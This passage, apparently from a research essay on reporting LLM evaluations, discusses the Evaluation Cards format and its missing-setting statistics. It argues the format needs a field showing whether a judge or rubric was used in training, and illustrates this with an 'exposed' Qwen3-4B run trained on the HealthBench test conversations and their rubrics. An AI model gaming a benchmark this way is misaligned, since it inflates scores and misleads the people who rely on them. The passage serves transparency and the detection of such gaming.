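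Readers can apply these limits only if they know what was exposed, and current reporting formats don't make that easy to find out. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a common format for evaluation results, based on a review of 52 papers and interviews with 12 practitioners, and applies it to about 102,000 published results on 635 benchmarks. In 96.5% of cases, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the evaluation, such as the sampling temperature. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported results, so readers usually depend on that party to disclose any exposure.

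The checklist behind the format covers the judge's model, prompt and settings, and evidence that someone tested the judge against independent checks. It also covers random seeds, optional stopping, the separation of tuning data from held-out data, and any secrecy around prompts or scorers. But the system has no data field for whether a judge or rubric contributed to training, so SERPO and the exposed run could have identical records apart from the model's name and the score. Developers could record this in the format's existing free-form fields, though a dedicated field would be easier to search and harder to overlook.

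A useful disclosure would name the training prompts, the training judge, the source of the criteria and the reporting grader. It would also say how the developer chose the settings and checkpoint, and how many times they repeated the training as well as the evaluation. For the exposed Qwen3-4B run, this takes only a few lines:

- **Training:** the 500 HealthBench test conversations, with Qwen3.6-27B applying their official rubrics
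- **Reporting:** GPT-5.1 with the same rubrics, on new responses to the same conversations
- **Checkpoint:** epoch 30, fixed in advance
- **Repetition:** three evaluations, with no repeated training reported

Publishing the responses as well would let other researchers grade them with a different judge, or without the rubric.
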